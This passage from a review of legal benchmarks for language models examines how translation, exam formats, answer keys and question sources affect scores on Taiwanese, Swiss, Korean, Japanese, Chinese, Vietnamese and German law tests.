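Translating a local test into another language keeps the local law and shows whether a model can use its knowledge of that law in the other language. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate Taiwan's state-exam questions into English and Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. For the English version, they gave Claude official translations of legal terms published by the Judicial Yuan, Taiwan's highest judicial body. They then tested GPT-4o on the 2,727 questions from 2024.

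GPT-4o scored 66.1% on the original questions and averaged about the same in the other two versions, but its scores in some areas of law moved in opposite directions. In English, it did better on the Fair Trade Act and on a law that requires public servants to declare their property. Chen and colleagues attribute these gains to the laws' American origins. The property-declaration law, for example, borrows from the US Ethics in Government Act of 1978, so its terms have precise English counterparts.

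GPT-4o did worse in English on tax, border control, labour disputes and disability rights, where many questions depend on a numerical threshold set by Taiwanese law. Numbers are easy to translate, but the model probably learned these from Chinese text and recalls them less reliably when the English wording no longer resembles the statute. The official vocabulary list may also have helped less on these topics, because it covers courts and litigation rather than taxes.

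In the Simplified Chinese version, Claude tended to replace formal legal terms with everyday ones. This helped GPT-4o on the Estate and Gift Tax Act but hurt it on the rules for assessing business income tax and on the Equalization of Land Rights Act, whose terms are specific to Taiwan.

The near-constant average is a firmer result than the link to American origins, which is plausible but needs testing with more questions and more models. Chen and colleagues do not publish the figures for each language, and their five years of questions cover 781 domestic laws, so most laws have only a handful of questions. If a law has ten, two lucky guesses raise its score by 20 percentage points. The team also translated the instructions along with the questions, so the experiment changed two things at once.

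An unchanged average can also be misleading. If GPT-4o answers 50 more questions correctly in English on laws with American roots and 50 fewer on tax and land law, the English test gives the right total but overstates the model's ability on the first group and understates it on the second, which would mislead a tax adviser in Taipei.

### Terms without a counterpart

The Taiwanese inheritance question from the first section is easy to translate because its facts are gifts, sons and sums of money. Its difficulty comes from the Civil Code. Other questions contain a term with no equivalent in the target language, so the translator has to choose how to convey it. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026), a general study of machine translation, argues that researchers usually treat translation as one-to-one, even though no single output captures the full meaning in such cases.

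In a test, each choice changes what the question measures. American law normally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call "consideration". German law has no such requirement. A translator who puts a question about consideration into German has three main options:

- Keep the English word. The item then partly tests English legal vocabulary.
- Explain the word as "something given in return for the promise". This hands the model part of the rule that it was supposed to recall.
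- Use the German *Gegenleistung*, the performance owed in exchange. This points the model towards German law, where even a promise of a gift is binding if a notary records it.

For some languages this problem affects almost every sentence. *Towards English* (2026) examines translations of Indian legal English into Mizo, a language of north-east India with no traditional legal vocabulary. In the Mizo texts, 55.3% of running words also occur in the English vocabulary. Translators nearly always kept English words for institutions and procedures, such as "court", "magistrate" and "bail". They kept "accused" in only 8.5% of cases and "conviction" in 5.0%, and otherwise used Mizo words. A test translated into Mizo would therefore mix English legal terms with ordinary words that may lack their precise legal sense.

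Related languages have the opposite problem, because terms that look alike can differ in legal meaning. Chinese and Japanese write "legal entity" with the same two characters, and the term has the same basic meaning in both systems. But *Building from Scratch* (2025), on mapping legal terms between languages, notes that this is not true of all similar-looking terms, so a program that matches characters would miss some differences.

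According to *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026), the international standard for legal translators, ISO 20771, has much stricter requirements than the general translation standard, including formal qualifications and substantial experience with legal texts. Chen, Hijazi, Mahadi and their colleagues all relied on machine translation.

### How well do models translate law?

The best evidence comes from Switzerland, where federal statutes are equally binding in German, French and Italian, so researchers have official translations for comparison. *SwiLTra-Bench* (Niklaus, Merane and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 180,000 aligned pairs of texts from statutes, headnotes (official summaries of leading court decisions) and Federal Supreme Court press releases. Some of the statutes also have versions in English and in Romansh, the fourth national language.

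People with Swiss law degrees compared a sample of machine translations with the official ones and scored their completeness and accuracy from 0 to 100, with two people independently scoring each translation.

| System | Statutes | Headnotes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.6 | 89.2 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 89.9 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, further trained on the Swiss texts | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| MADLAD-400-7B, a specialised translation model | 83.8 | 71.8 |

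These models date from 2024, and current ones are probably better. All four did better on statutes, which have a regular structure, than on headnotes, which condense a court's reasoning. Exam questions, which contain facts and arguments, are probably more like headnotes.

The experts often disagreed about quality. Their agreement was 0.56 for statutes and 0.41 for headnotes, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Automatic checks are a weak substitute for a lawyer. The best automatic judge Niklaus and colleagues built, a combination of two small language models, had a correlation of only 0.53 with the experts' scores.

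A high average translation score doesn't guarantee a sound test. Dropping "unless" from a long statute might lower its score by a few points out of 100, but dropping it from a multiple-choice question can reverse the correct answer.

Switzerland is also the easiest case for legal translation, because the legislature has already settled which French term corresponds to which German one, and both refer to the same law. Nobody has matched the terms of American and Saudi law in this way. Even in Switzerland, a benchmark should start from the German, French or Italian versions rather than the English ones. The English versions are not binding, the lawyers on the team found them occasionally less precise, and every model scored lower when it translated from English than from the other three languages.

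### The same task in several languages

A model may score differently even on a perfectly translated test, because it can be weaker in one language than in another. Measuring this effect requires keeping the law constant and varying only the language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing this with European Union texts.

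In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, wrote key phrases for EU court judgments in six official languages, with 200 judgments per language. Another Gemini model graded the results from 1 to 5. Maltese scored 3.79, English 3.77, Bulgarian 3.76, Swedish 3.70, French 3.50 and Greek 3.32. Maltese has far fewer speakers than French, so the amount of text in a language does not explain the order. Some of the differences may come from the grading model, which also had to read Greek and the other languages.

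In a second test, Gemini judged the fairness of clauses from online terms of service in English, German, Italian and Polish. With a plain instruction, it classified 52% of the Polish clauses correctly and 43–45% in the other three languages. Ioannou and colleagues then told it to consider only the legal effect on consumers and not to hesitate to give a strong verdict. Accuracy rose to 66% in English, 65% in Polish, 63% in German and 61% in Italian. Polish was 7 points ahead of the next-best language under the first instruction and 1 point behind English under the second, so comparing languages with a single prompt is unreliable.

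The largest gap appeared on *LEXam*, the Swiss law exams, where Gemini 2.5 Flash got 74% of the English multiple-choice questions right and 51% of the German ones. This does not show that the model is 23 points worse in German, because nothing indicates that the two groups contain the same questions. The English ones may come from easier or more international courses. On open questions in English, the same model occasionally answered in German despite an instruction to use English, probably because the questions contained German legal terms.

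Ioannou and colleagues also report that models tend to do better in languages whose grammar resembles that of English. This finding rests on a combined score that exaggerates small gaps. On LEXam, for example, German is compared only with English and so gets the lowest possible value. The pattern may be real, but Maltese, the least similar to English of the languages tested, is an exception in the EU results.

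### When is translation a sound shortcut?

Translation works well when the model receives the text that contains the answer, as with the Google item. It also works when one law governs every language version, as in Switzerland or the EU, provided the test uses the official versions. Translating a local exam into English can reveal whether a low score comes from the language or from the law.

It is harder to say whether a translated test is enough for a developer who only wants to know which of several models is best. That depends on whether it ranks the models in the same order as a local test. No study in this section tests this for law, but Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) did so for general knowledge in *Gold vs. Translation*. They gave 29 models MMLU questions machine-translated into five Nordic and Baltic languages, and compared the rankings with those from tests originally written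 in those languages.

The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two tests rank all models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For Swedish university-entrance and professional exams, tau was 0.89, meaning the two tests disagreed about which model was better in roughly 22 of the 406 pairs formed by the 29 models. For questions about Swedish people and events, tau was 0.51, meaning they disagreed on roughly 100 pairs. Only these questions required written answers, so the format may explain part of the difference.

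Official Danish citizenship and residence exams are the closest of these tests to a national law exam. Their tau of 0.82 with the translated test may partly reflect general ability, since strong models do well on almost any test. To check this, Thellmann and colleagues first predicted each model's Danish exam score from its size and its reading ability in Danish, then added its score on the translated questions. Adding that score explained only 0.9 percentage points more of the variation between models, compared with 12.8 points for the Swedish exams. The translated test and the Danish exam also shared only three of their top five models.

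A translated test can therefore separate strong models from weak ones, but it is a poor way to choose between the best few, which is what a law firm or court usually has to do. Law is probably closer to the Danish case than to the Swedish exams, since much of it is specific to one country. A developer can check a translated test by giving the same models a few hundred local questions and counting how many pairs of models change order.

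## What must a test of a civil-law system measure?

Designers of both locally written and translated benchmarks have to decide which part of legal work to test. In civil-law countries, the standard account of that work is the legal syllogism, in which a statute attaches a consequence to certain conditions, the facts of the case meet those conditions, and the consequence therefore follows. Lawyers call the second step subsumption, although some use the word for the whole method. This second step is the hardest to test, because a model can reproduce a statute word for word and still be wrong about whether the facts meet its conditions.

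### Four steps in a German exam answer

German law students learn to write the syllogism out in a fixed form, the *Gutachtenstil* or opinion style. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a benchmark of German law, divide it into four steps. Suppose a 16-year-old buys a phone for €600 without asking her parents. She pays €50 from her pocket money and agrees to pay the rest in instalments. An exam answer on the pocket-money rule would go roughly like this:

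1. Rule to be examined (*Obersatz*): the contract could be valid from the start under section 110 of the Civil Code.
2. Definition: section 110 requires the minor to have performed her side of the contract with money that her parents gave her for this purpose or to spend freely. She has performed only once she has paid the whole price.
3. Application to the facts (*Subsumtion*): the €50 was hers to spend freely, but she still owes €550, so she has not performed.
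4. Result (*Ergebnis*): the contract is not valid under section 110.

The student would then start again with the next rule, for example whether the parents approved the purchase afterwards.

A German judge writes in the opposite order, giving the result first (the contract is not valid under section 110) and then the reason (the girl has paid only €50 of the €600). The student's order puts every step on paper, where an examiner can check it. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide a missing application step. A fluent answer might quote section 110 correctly, observe that the money was pocket money and declare the contract valid without considering whether €50 counts as performance. German examiners therefore mark the whole solution and not only the result.

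According to Nagl and colleagues, this written form is specific to Germany, but the reasoning behind it is common to civil-law countries. A Korean or Taiwanese benchmark can therefore test subsumption without asking for essays in the German style.

Their own benchmark contains both full cases and 531 short questions on legal principles, and the same models compare differently on the two. An LLM judge marked all the answers from 0 to 100. On the short questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro (83.2), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81.6) and GPT-5.4 (80.3) were nearly level. On 581 exam cases from a law-student journal, Gemini scored 61.8 and GPT-5.4 scored 60.4, but Sonnet scored only 51.5. The marking schemes differ, so little can be concluded from the overall drop of roughly 20 to 30 points. Sonnet's gap behind the other two on the cases is more interesting, because it was almost absent on the short questions.

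### How different is the common law?

LegalBench bases its task types on IRAC, the law-school scheme of issue, rule, application and conclusion. The IRAC steps match those of the German Gutachtenstil almost one to one. The main difference is that the first step of the Gutachtenstil already names the provision, while an IRAC answer may open with a bare question such as "Is the contract valid?"

Researchers also use IRAC for civil-law countries. Oh and colleagues built the marking criteria for their Korean essay questions around its four parts. *VLegal-Bench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese law, has models write judicial reasoning in IRAC form.

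The traditions differ more in where the rule comes from. A code lists the conditions, and the lawyer checks them one by one. With precedents, the lawyer has to draw the rule out of an earlier decision and argue that the new facts are similar enough. For the MMLU question about the salesman injured by a hermit's buried explosive, an American lawyer might begin with *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages for a thief injured by a spring-loaded shotgun in an empty farmhouse. With no statute listing the steps, the lawyer would then compare the facts of the two cases. The salesman did less wrong than the thief, and the hermit's trap was at least as dangerous, so the salesman's claim looks stronger.

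A good test item on subsumption has facts that meet some conditions of a rule but narrowly miss another, as with the €50 payment. A good item on precedent has a new case that resembles an old one in some respects and differs in others.

Benchmark papers often overstate the contrast, though. Nguyen and colleagues describe existing legal benchmarks as largely reflecting common-law systems, but the three they cite all test Chinese law, which is codified. Civil-law courts also follow leading cases, most visibly in the definition step. Section 110 does not say whether a minor may freely spend money that she wins with her pocket money. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest civil court, heard the case of a minor who had bought a lottery ticket with pocket money and used the winnings to buy a car. The court held that section 110 did not cover the car. German students learn this case,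 and an answer that relies only on the wording of the section could easily reach the opposite result. Lower courts in civil-law countries are usually free in theory to depart from such decisions, but a judge who does so can expect to be reversed.

Bar exams in Japan and Korea test precedent as well as the codes. Andrew Shin's *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* reprints three questions from the 2024 exam, and all three refer to precedents. The Korean evidence is stronger. Oh and colleagues took the 300 multiple-choice questions from the 2024 and 2025 bar exams and kept the 283, about 94%, whose expert commentary cited at least one precedent. A test of Korean law based only on the codes would therefore leave out precedent, which nearly every multiple-choice question on the country's own bar exam involves.

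### One estate, four calculations

The Taiwanese inheritance question that all 13 models got wrong shows what a multiple-choice item can and cannot reveal about these steps. The exam calls the son who studied abroad B and the son who opened a shop C. Each received NT$1.5 million, and the parent left NT$3 million. In the German form, the solution is:

1. Rule: B could be entitled to half of an estate that includes earlier gifts, under Article 1173 of Taiwan's Civil Code.
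2. Definition: Article 1173 adds a gift back to the estate if an heir received it for marriage, for setting up a separate household or for a business. It makes an exception if the giver declared otherwise at the time. The amount then comes off that heir's share.
3. Application: C's shop is a business, so his gift counts. Studying abroad is not one of the three purposes, so B's gift does not. The question mentions no contrary declaration.
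4. Result: the estate counts as NT$4.5 million, and B receives NT$2.25 million.

There are only four ways to treat the two gifts (amounts in millions of NT$):

| Gifts added back | Estate | Share of each son | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 |
| Only the shop gift (correct) | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Only the study gift | 4.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75 |

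Eleven models answered NT$1.5 million, and they could have made either of two mistakes. A model that has never learned Article 1173 would halve the cash. A model that knows the principle but thinks study abroad counts would add both gifts back, so its error is in the definition or the application. The two models that answered NT$0.75 million may have applied the rule the wrong way round, or they may have subtracted one gift from the cash and halved the rest. Chen and colleagues prompted the models to reason before answering, so the full outputs might show which mistakes the models made, but the paper reports only the final choices.

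Adding both gifts back is an understandable mistake. Section 2050 of the German Civil Code counts what a parent spent on a child's professional training if it was more than the parent's means justified. German law strongly influenced Taiwan's civil law, and a model trained on more German inheritance law than Taiwanese could well apply the German rule to a Taiwanese case.

Few of the questions that every model got wrong are of this kind. Those 290 questions, 1.76% of the total, came from 149 statutes, most of them obscure, such as the act that sets up the National Palace Museum. The models most likely never learned the rules in these obscure statutes. Only 11 of the questions concerned the Civil Code, and most of these were about dividing estates or time limits for claims, where the answer requires a calculation as well as an article.

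### Separating knowledge from application

A wrong answer can come from not knowing the law or from misapplying it, so several benchmarks try to test knowledge and application separately. LawBench, a 2023 Chinese test by Fei and colleagues, sorts its tasks into three levels borrowed from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning goals that teachers have used since 1956. Two tasks test memorisation (for example, reciting an article of law given its number), ten test understanding (for example, finding the point in dispute between two parties), and eight test application (for example, predicting a prison sentence).

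The team expected models to need the lower skills before they could excel at the higher ones. GPT-4 did not appear to fit this pattern, scoring 15 on reciting articles and 78 on adding up the money involved in a crime. But the two scores aren't on the same scale, because recitation is scored by how closely the wording matches the official text and the sums by whether the figure is right. The levels describe what a task is about and are a poor guide to its difficulty.

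LawBench also makes a more direct comparison. It has models predict the prison term in 500 criminal cases twice, once from the facts, the charge and the number of the relevant article, and once with the article's text added. The score reflects how close the predicted term is to the real one on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of 100.

| Model (2023) | Article number only | With the article's text |
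|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatGPT | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Chat (7B) | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| InternLM-Chat (7B) | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 76.2 | 73.6 |

Four of these six models did slightly worse with the text. Fei and colleagues concluded that most models could not make good use of statutes. (Chen and colleagues cite LawBench for the opposite finding, that models generally do better with the text, which these results don't support.)

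The experiment is a weak test of that conclusion, however. China's article on theft allows up to three years in prison for an ordinary case, and the judge decides whether a thief gets eight months or fourteen. A model could understand the article perfectly and still have to guess the prison term. The researchers also placed the article at the end of the prompt and cut overlong prompts from the end, so some of the statute may have been missing in long cases. The models are three years old, and the result is now mostly of historical interest.

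*A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes two later Chinese benchmarks that refined the levels. LexEval has six, adding logical inference, discrimination, generation and ethics to memorisation and understanding. LAiW replaces Bloom's taxonomy with three levels based on the legal syllogism, from retrieving basic information through simple inference to complex application. These levels are closer to what a judge does, since each corresponds to part of the reasoning.

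*CLaw* (2025) goes furthest in testing recall of statutes separately from legal reasoning. Its recall test covers all 306 Chinese national statutes, broken down into 64,849 entries as small as a subparagraph. A separate set of 254 problems, drawn from materials of China's Supreme Court, tests reasoning about cases. Among ten models, those that recalled statutes more accurately also tended to score higher on reasoning. This would be expected even if recall did not help reasoning, because stronger models tend to be better at both. The exception, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, is more informative. It recalled statutes very well but was worse than models that had memorised less at working out from the facts which articles applied.

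### Vietnam's layered code

The same gap appears on a larger scale in Vietnam. Vietnamese statutes divide into articles, clauses and points, which refer to one another across documents, and the legislature amends them often. Nguyen and colleagues started from 55,000 documents in force and had lawyers write 10,450 items for 22 tasks. The benchmark's five levels are recall, understanding and structuring, reasoning, writing, and ethics. A 2026 version, *Benchmarking Vietnamese Legal Knowledge of Large Language Models*, also calls it VietLegal.

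In one recall task, models must identify the article that corresponds to a legal term, concept or question. The best model got 87.9% right. The same model got 41.7% on a reasoning task, where models must identify the article that applies to a user's short query. (The paper's text gives a best score of 43.8%, perhaps from one of two models missing from the table.) Every model that scored above 50% on the recall task scored below 44% on the reasoning task. Some of the drop may come from more plausible wrong options in the reasoning task, but its size and consistency fit what happened to Doubao: a model can get an article's content right without identifying a situation where the article applies.

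The model that scored 41.7% also predicted court decisions correctly 90.7% of the time. The cases were different, so the comparison is loose. Even so, a model that usually predicts the outcome but seldom names the article is not doing the part of the work that a German examiner marks. Taiwan's judgment-prediction task shows a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best model there on most measures of the outcome, but only 5.7% of its statutory citations were accurate. About a quarter of its citations were to provisions that do not exist.

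Two of the Vietnamese tasks look hard but may not measure much. One asks how documents relate in time, for example which decree amended or repealed another. No model reached 28%, and the highest score came from Llama-2-13b, an old model that did badly on nearly every other task. These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They may mean that the models can't identify amendments, or that the questions are flawed.

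The other task asks whether two provisions conflict. Nguyen and colleagues report separate F1 scores for the "conflict" and "no conflict" answers. CMC-AI-Legal-32B, a model trained on Vietnamese law, scored 86.4 on "conflict", while many general models scored zero. Nguyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the company that makes the model, credit its legal training. But Llama-2-13b scored 85.9 on "conflict" and zero on "no conflict", as a model would if it answered "conflict" every time. That strategy scores well because about three quarters of the items do contain a conflict. CMC-AI-Legal-32B scored only 13.3 on "no conflict", so it did barely better than that strategy. The lawyers found the task difficult too. Two junior lawyers could not agree on 31 of its 161 items, so a senior lawyer had to decide them. There were 111 such items in the whole benchmark.

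### Giving the model the law first

Another way to separate knowledge from application is to supply the knowledge. The Korean benchmark KCL pairs each question with the precedents that the expert commentary cites, about four per question. Every model answers twice, once from memory and once with those precedents in the prompt. Oh and colleagues treat the first score as a measure of knowledge and the second as a measure of reasoning. The table gives scores in %. The multiple-choice questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

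| Model | Multiple choice, from memory | Multiple choice, with precedents | Essays, from memory | Essays, with precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.1 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.9 | 85.2 | 47.6 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5 | 53.9 | 84.2 | 57.5 | 72.8 |
| A.X 4.0 (trained for Korean) | 49.1 | 71.3 | 34.7 | 52.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 29.2 | 64.1 | 31.6 | 56.0 |

The two bottom rows show why the method is useful. A.X 4.0, a Korean company's model, was 20 points ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss from memory. When both models were given the precedents, the lead shrank to 7 points, and gpt-oss overtook A.X 4.0 on essays. Much of A.X 4.0's advantage was knowledge of Korean law. Similarly, large models without special training in reasoning beat small reasoning models by an average of 5.8 points from memory and 0.1 points with the precedents.

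The second score, with precedents supplied, probably measures a mixture of careful reading, reasoning and whatever statutory knowledge the model already has. Korean exam questions often ask whether a statement agrees with what the Supreme Court has held. If the decision is in the prompt, the model may only need to find the right passage and compare, as it did with Google's terms of service in the previous section. The precedents also reveal which issues matter, and spotting those is much of the work in an essay. Oh and colleagues supply precedents without the codes, so a model that does not know the Civil Code is still at a disadvantage.

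Another limit, which Oh and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method assumes perfect retrieval. In *Developing a Pragmatic Benchmark for Assessing Korean Legal Language Understanding*, models took the Korean bar exam with retrieval from a general collection of statutes and precedents, and Oh and colleagues describe the gains as negligible. Supplying the right four precedents, by contrast, adds 20 to 35 points for most models. This large difference suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant law.

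The Korean gains also change how to interpret the 2023 LawBench result. Supplying a source helps a lot when the source settles the question, as a Supreme Court decision often does, and very little when it leaves the answer to a judge's discretion. A benchmark meant to test whether models can apply a statute should therefore use questions that the statute decides.

### Does splitting exam questions change the test?

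Cao and colleagues built JBE-QA from the multiple-choice part of the Japanese bar exam because they think that part tests knowledge of the law more than its application, while the essay part tests application. They split the questions into single true/false statements to see exactly which points of law a model gets wrong, and because an earlier Japanese competition had done the same.

Some of the statements do test whether a model can apply the law to a short set of facts. One in the 2024 exam says that a man who alters the number on a losing lottery ticket to match the winning one has committed the crime of altering a private document. The official answer is "false", because Japanese law treats a lottery ticket as a security, and altering a security is a separate crime. To reason its way to that answer, a model has to know how the law defines a security and see that the ticket is one, but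 it also has an even chance of guessing correctly. The results suggest that working through the statements helps. With four worked examples, Claude Opus 4.1 scored an F1 of 0.799 without extended reasoning and 0.861 with it.

Splitting the questions into statements reduced the test's coverage, because Cao and colleagues dropped 52 questions that they could not convert, 46 of them from criminal law.

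Shin goes further, arguing that an exam question requires a candidate to judge several statements together, and that splitting the question removes this requirement. To test this, he trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on statements from JBE-QA and another on a much smaller set of intact exam questions from 2019 to 2023. He then tested the models on the 2024 exam in its original format, where the pass mark was 93 out of 175. He also tried "self-verification", in which the same model is given the question again with its own answer and corrects only clear mistakes. The scores are averages of three runs.

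| Version of GPT-4.1 | Score | Score with self-verification |
|---|---|---|
| No further training, five worked examples | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on JBE-QA statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on intact questions | 92.3 | 94.7 |

The large gap of 28 points between the two kinds of training concerns how to train a model for the exam, but Cao and colleagues offer JBE-QA as a way to test one. A model trained to label one statement at a time has not practised the exam's answer format. When asked about three statements, the version trained on JBE-QA once gave four digits. With self-verification it gained nearly 17 points and overtook the model that had no further training, so it may have learned some law that the format had hidden. The experiment also covers only one exam year and one base model from April 2025, which newer models have since surpassed.

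Splitting does change the score, however, because the real exam gives partial credit. In a question with five statements worth four points, one mistake leaves two points and two mistakes leave none. The model from the first section's example, which judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, gets all five right in 33% of such questions and exactly four right in 41%. It therefore earns on average about 2.1 of the 4 points, or 53%, which was also the share of points needed to pass in 2024. With three statements worth three points, the same model would earn 64%.

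These figures help estimate how much of the difference between the two tests comes from legal reasoning and how much from the scoring rule. On JBE-QA, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.724 without examples. If that means it was right about 72% of the time, it should earn between 38% and 52% of the exam's points, depending on the length of the questions. It earned 67 of 175, or 38%. The estimate is rough, because F1 is not accuracy, the exam years differ and some questions have other formats. Shin's joint reasoning could explain some of the drop, but the scoring rule could account for most of it.

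Judging statements together does not always make a question harder. Another question from 2024 gives five statements about who inherits and asks for the option that lists the two wrong ones. A candidate who knows that an unmarried partner does not inherit, and that a grandchild cannot inherit in place of a child who renounces the inheritance, can answer without knowing anything about the other three statements. JBE-QA would test all five. It is better for finding out which rules a model gets wrong, but showing that a model would pass the Japanese bar exam requires the intact questions and the official points.

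## Where do the questions and official answers come from?

Outsiders trust a pass mark on the Japanese bar exam because a public body wrote the questions, set the answers and decided how many points each question is worth. Benchmark builders can rarely create that authority themselves, so most reuse state examinations, material from court registries, or exams and practice cases from law schools and journals. A few pay lawyers to write new questions.

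| Source | Who stands behind the answer | Scale | Copyright | Privacy | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State examinations | Examiners, through an official key; for essays, sometimes only a list of points or nothing | Dozens to thousands of questions a year | Depends on national law, often no obstacle | Invented facts, little risk | Sometimes, for candidates |
| Court registries | The court that decided the case | Tens of thousands of cases or more | Usually no obstacle | Real people, even after courts remove names | None |
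| Law-school exams and journals | A professor or another author | Dozens to thousands of questions | Builders need permission | Invented facts, but student answers are personal data | Rarely |
| New questions by lawyers | The lawyers who wrote them | As many as the budget allows | Builders own the questions | Invented facts | Only if builders pay people to sit the test |

An exam key records the answer examiners expect from every competent candidate, whereas a court judgment records what one court decided, and another judge might have imposed a different sentence without making a mistake. Judgments are the better source of realistic facts, but an exam key is a more reliable basis for marking a model's answer wrong.

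### Building TW-LegalBench

The Taiwanese benchmark uses both kinds of material. Chen and colleagues built it as follows:

1. They downloaded the question papers and answer keys of the professional legal exams that Taiwan's Ministry of Examination held from 2020 to 2024. The 360 files cover 85 exam subjects, for civil servants, court staff, police officers and professions such as lawyers.
2. They kept only questions on law with exactly one accepted answer, which left 16,493.
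3. Two law students, one in the final undergraduate year and one in the first year of a master's degree, recorded whether each question concerned domestic or international law and which statute or convention it came from.
4. They added 117 essay questions from the exams for judges, prosecutors and lawyers. For these the ministry publishes a list of points that an answer should contain.
5. They took first-instance criminal judgments from 2013 to 2024 from the open-data platform of the Judicial Yuan. They dropped judgments without separate sections for the result, the facts and the reasoning, and judgments with very short sections. Sampling by type of offence then gave 14,325 judgments covering more than 700 offences.
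6. They drew the 535 test cases from the 107 offences with at least ten judgments each, which left 13,790 judgments for training.

The statute labels show where a model is weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average of 81.0% on the multiple-choice questions combines 89.4% on constitutional law with 78.1% on administrative law, which has far more statutes, many of them obscure and frequently amended. Most single statutes have too few questions for such a comparison. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the two students agreed.

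Every offence in the test set supplies the same number of cases, so the average score gives each offence equal weight, however often it comes before Taiwanese courts. Step 5 also removes many summary judgments, the short form that courts use for simple cases, because these often merge the facts with the reasoning.

### What does the single-answer filter remove?

Step 2 can remove questions on controversial or very recent topics. According to Chen and colleagues, examiners generally avoid these topics. When they do ask about one, they may accept several answers so as not to penalise candidates who have not caught up with an amendment.

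TW-LegalBench drops exam questions for which the examiners accepted more than one answer. This can happen when the law has recently changed. If the legislature lengthens a notice period from 10 to 20 days in May and an exam in July asks how long the period is, the examiners may accept both figures because some candidates studied from last year's textbook. Dropping the question removes a test of whether a model knows about the change. TW-LegalBench also drops questions on which two respectable legal opinions exist, and LegalBench leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers disagree, so neither test can show whether a model recognises that a point of law is unsettled.

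Chen and colleagues do not say how many questions they dropped for this reason. The commission that publishes the Ukrainian exam bank for judges has withdrawn 385 of its 12,415 questions (3.1%), which gives a rough idea of how often official questions have problems. Withdrawing a question is a more drastic step than accepting a second answer, so the Taiwanese share could well be higher.

Builders could keep these questions and count any officially accepted answer as correct. They would need to report scores on them separately, because a model that guesses is right half the time when two of four options are accepted.

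### Where official authority stops

The official key to a multiple-choice question gives only the correct letter, so anything more detailed must come from another source. Chen and colleagues relied on their two students to name the statute. *Knowing the Form, Not the Function* (2026) took the exact provision behind 240 questions from the 2022 and 2025 Taiwanese bar exams from two independent commercial solution manuals. The researchers checked the provisions against the official law database and dropped two questions with extraction defects. The database can confirm that an article exists and what it says, but the claim that the article decides the question still rests on the manuals.

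Official answers to essay questions vary more from country to country. In Brazil, examiners publish a reference answer with comments and a table showing how many marks each element earns. The OAB-Bench benchmark uses these for 105 bar-exam questions. Taiwan's published answer points do not always come with marks, so Chen and colleagues had the LLM judges divide the marks among the points. In those cases, the scores depend partly on weights that examiners did not set.

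Greece has the least official guidance of the three. The exam committee marks answers from 1 to 10 without explicit guidelines, and Chlapanis and colleagues took their solutions from a booklet of past papers with suggested answers. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026), which uses the same questions to test search systems, calls these suggested answers official. It leaves out 27 of the 310 questions, 16 because the solution cites no article and 11 because it cites an article missing from the collection that the systems search.

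The Greek exam is held twice a year, with one paper in each of five areas of law, and produces about 47 questions a year. Taiwan's exams add some 3,300 multiple-choice questions a year but only 23 or 24 essays. Greece therefore produces about twice as many written questions as Taiwan, though ten years of its papers contain only 53 on criminal law.

### Swiss law exams

Law schools cover subjects that bar exams leave out, and their exams often come with full solutions. *LEXam* draws on 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich, held between 2016 and 2023. Professors wrote both the questions and the solutions. The latest version has 7,537 questions. The paper's comparison table gives an older total of 4,886, and the table in the first section of this reference gives another older total, 3,628.

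The total includes 2,841 open questions taken directly from the exams and 4,696 multiple-choice questions that the team generated from 398 multiple-choice and 363 true/false originals, an average of about six per original. Questions from the same original test the same few points of law, so a model that misunderstands one rule can get several questions wrong. The 4,696 questions therefore cover much less law than 4,696 separate exam questions would.

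The team also chose the number of options. A typical question lists numbered statements and offers combinations such as "i and iii". Five statements allow 32 combinations (2⁵). The team tested seven models on the same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 68.6% with 4 options to 35.6% with 32, while the chance of guessing correctly fell from 25% to about 3%.

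Each question carries labels for its language, area of law, course, year and jurisdiction. The jurisdiction is "Swiss", "international", which includes foreign law, or "generic", for subjects such as legal history and legal philosophy. *LEXam* gives the counts for the 2,541 open questions in the test set, which add up as follows:

| Language | Swiss | International or foreign | Generic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
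| German | 1,587 | 141 | 377 | 2,105 |
| English | 9 | 369 | 58 | 436 |
| Both | 1,596 | 510 | 435 | 2,541 |

Of these questions, 62.8% concern Swiss law, and only nine of those are in English. The models did better on the English questions than on the German ones, and better on international and generic questions than on Swiss ones. These two differences may largely reflect the same effect, since nearly all the Swiss questions are in German. The Swiss questions alone are a better measure of how well a model handles Swiss law than the full set.

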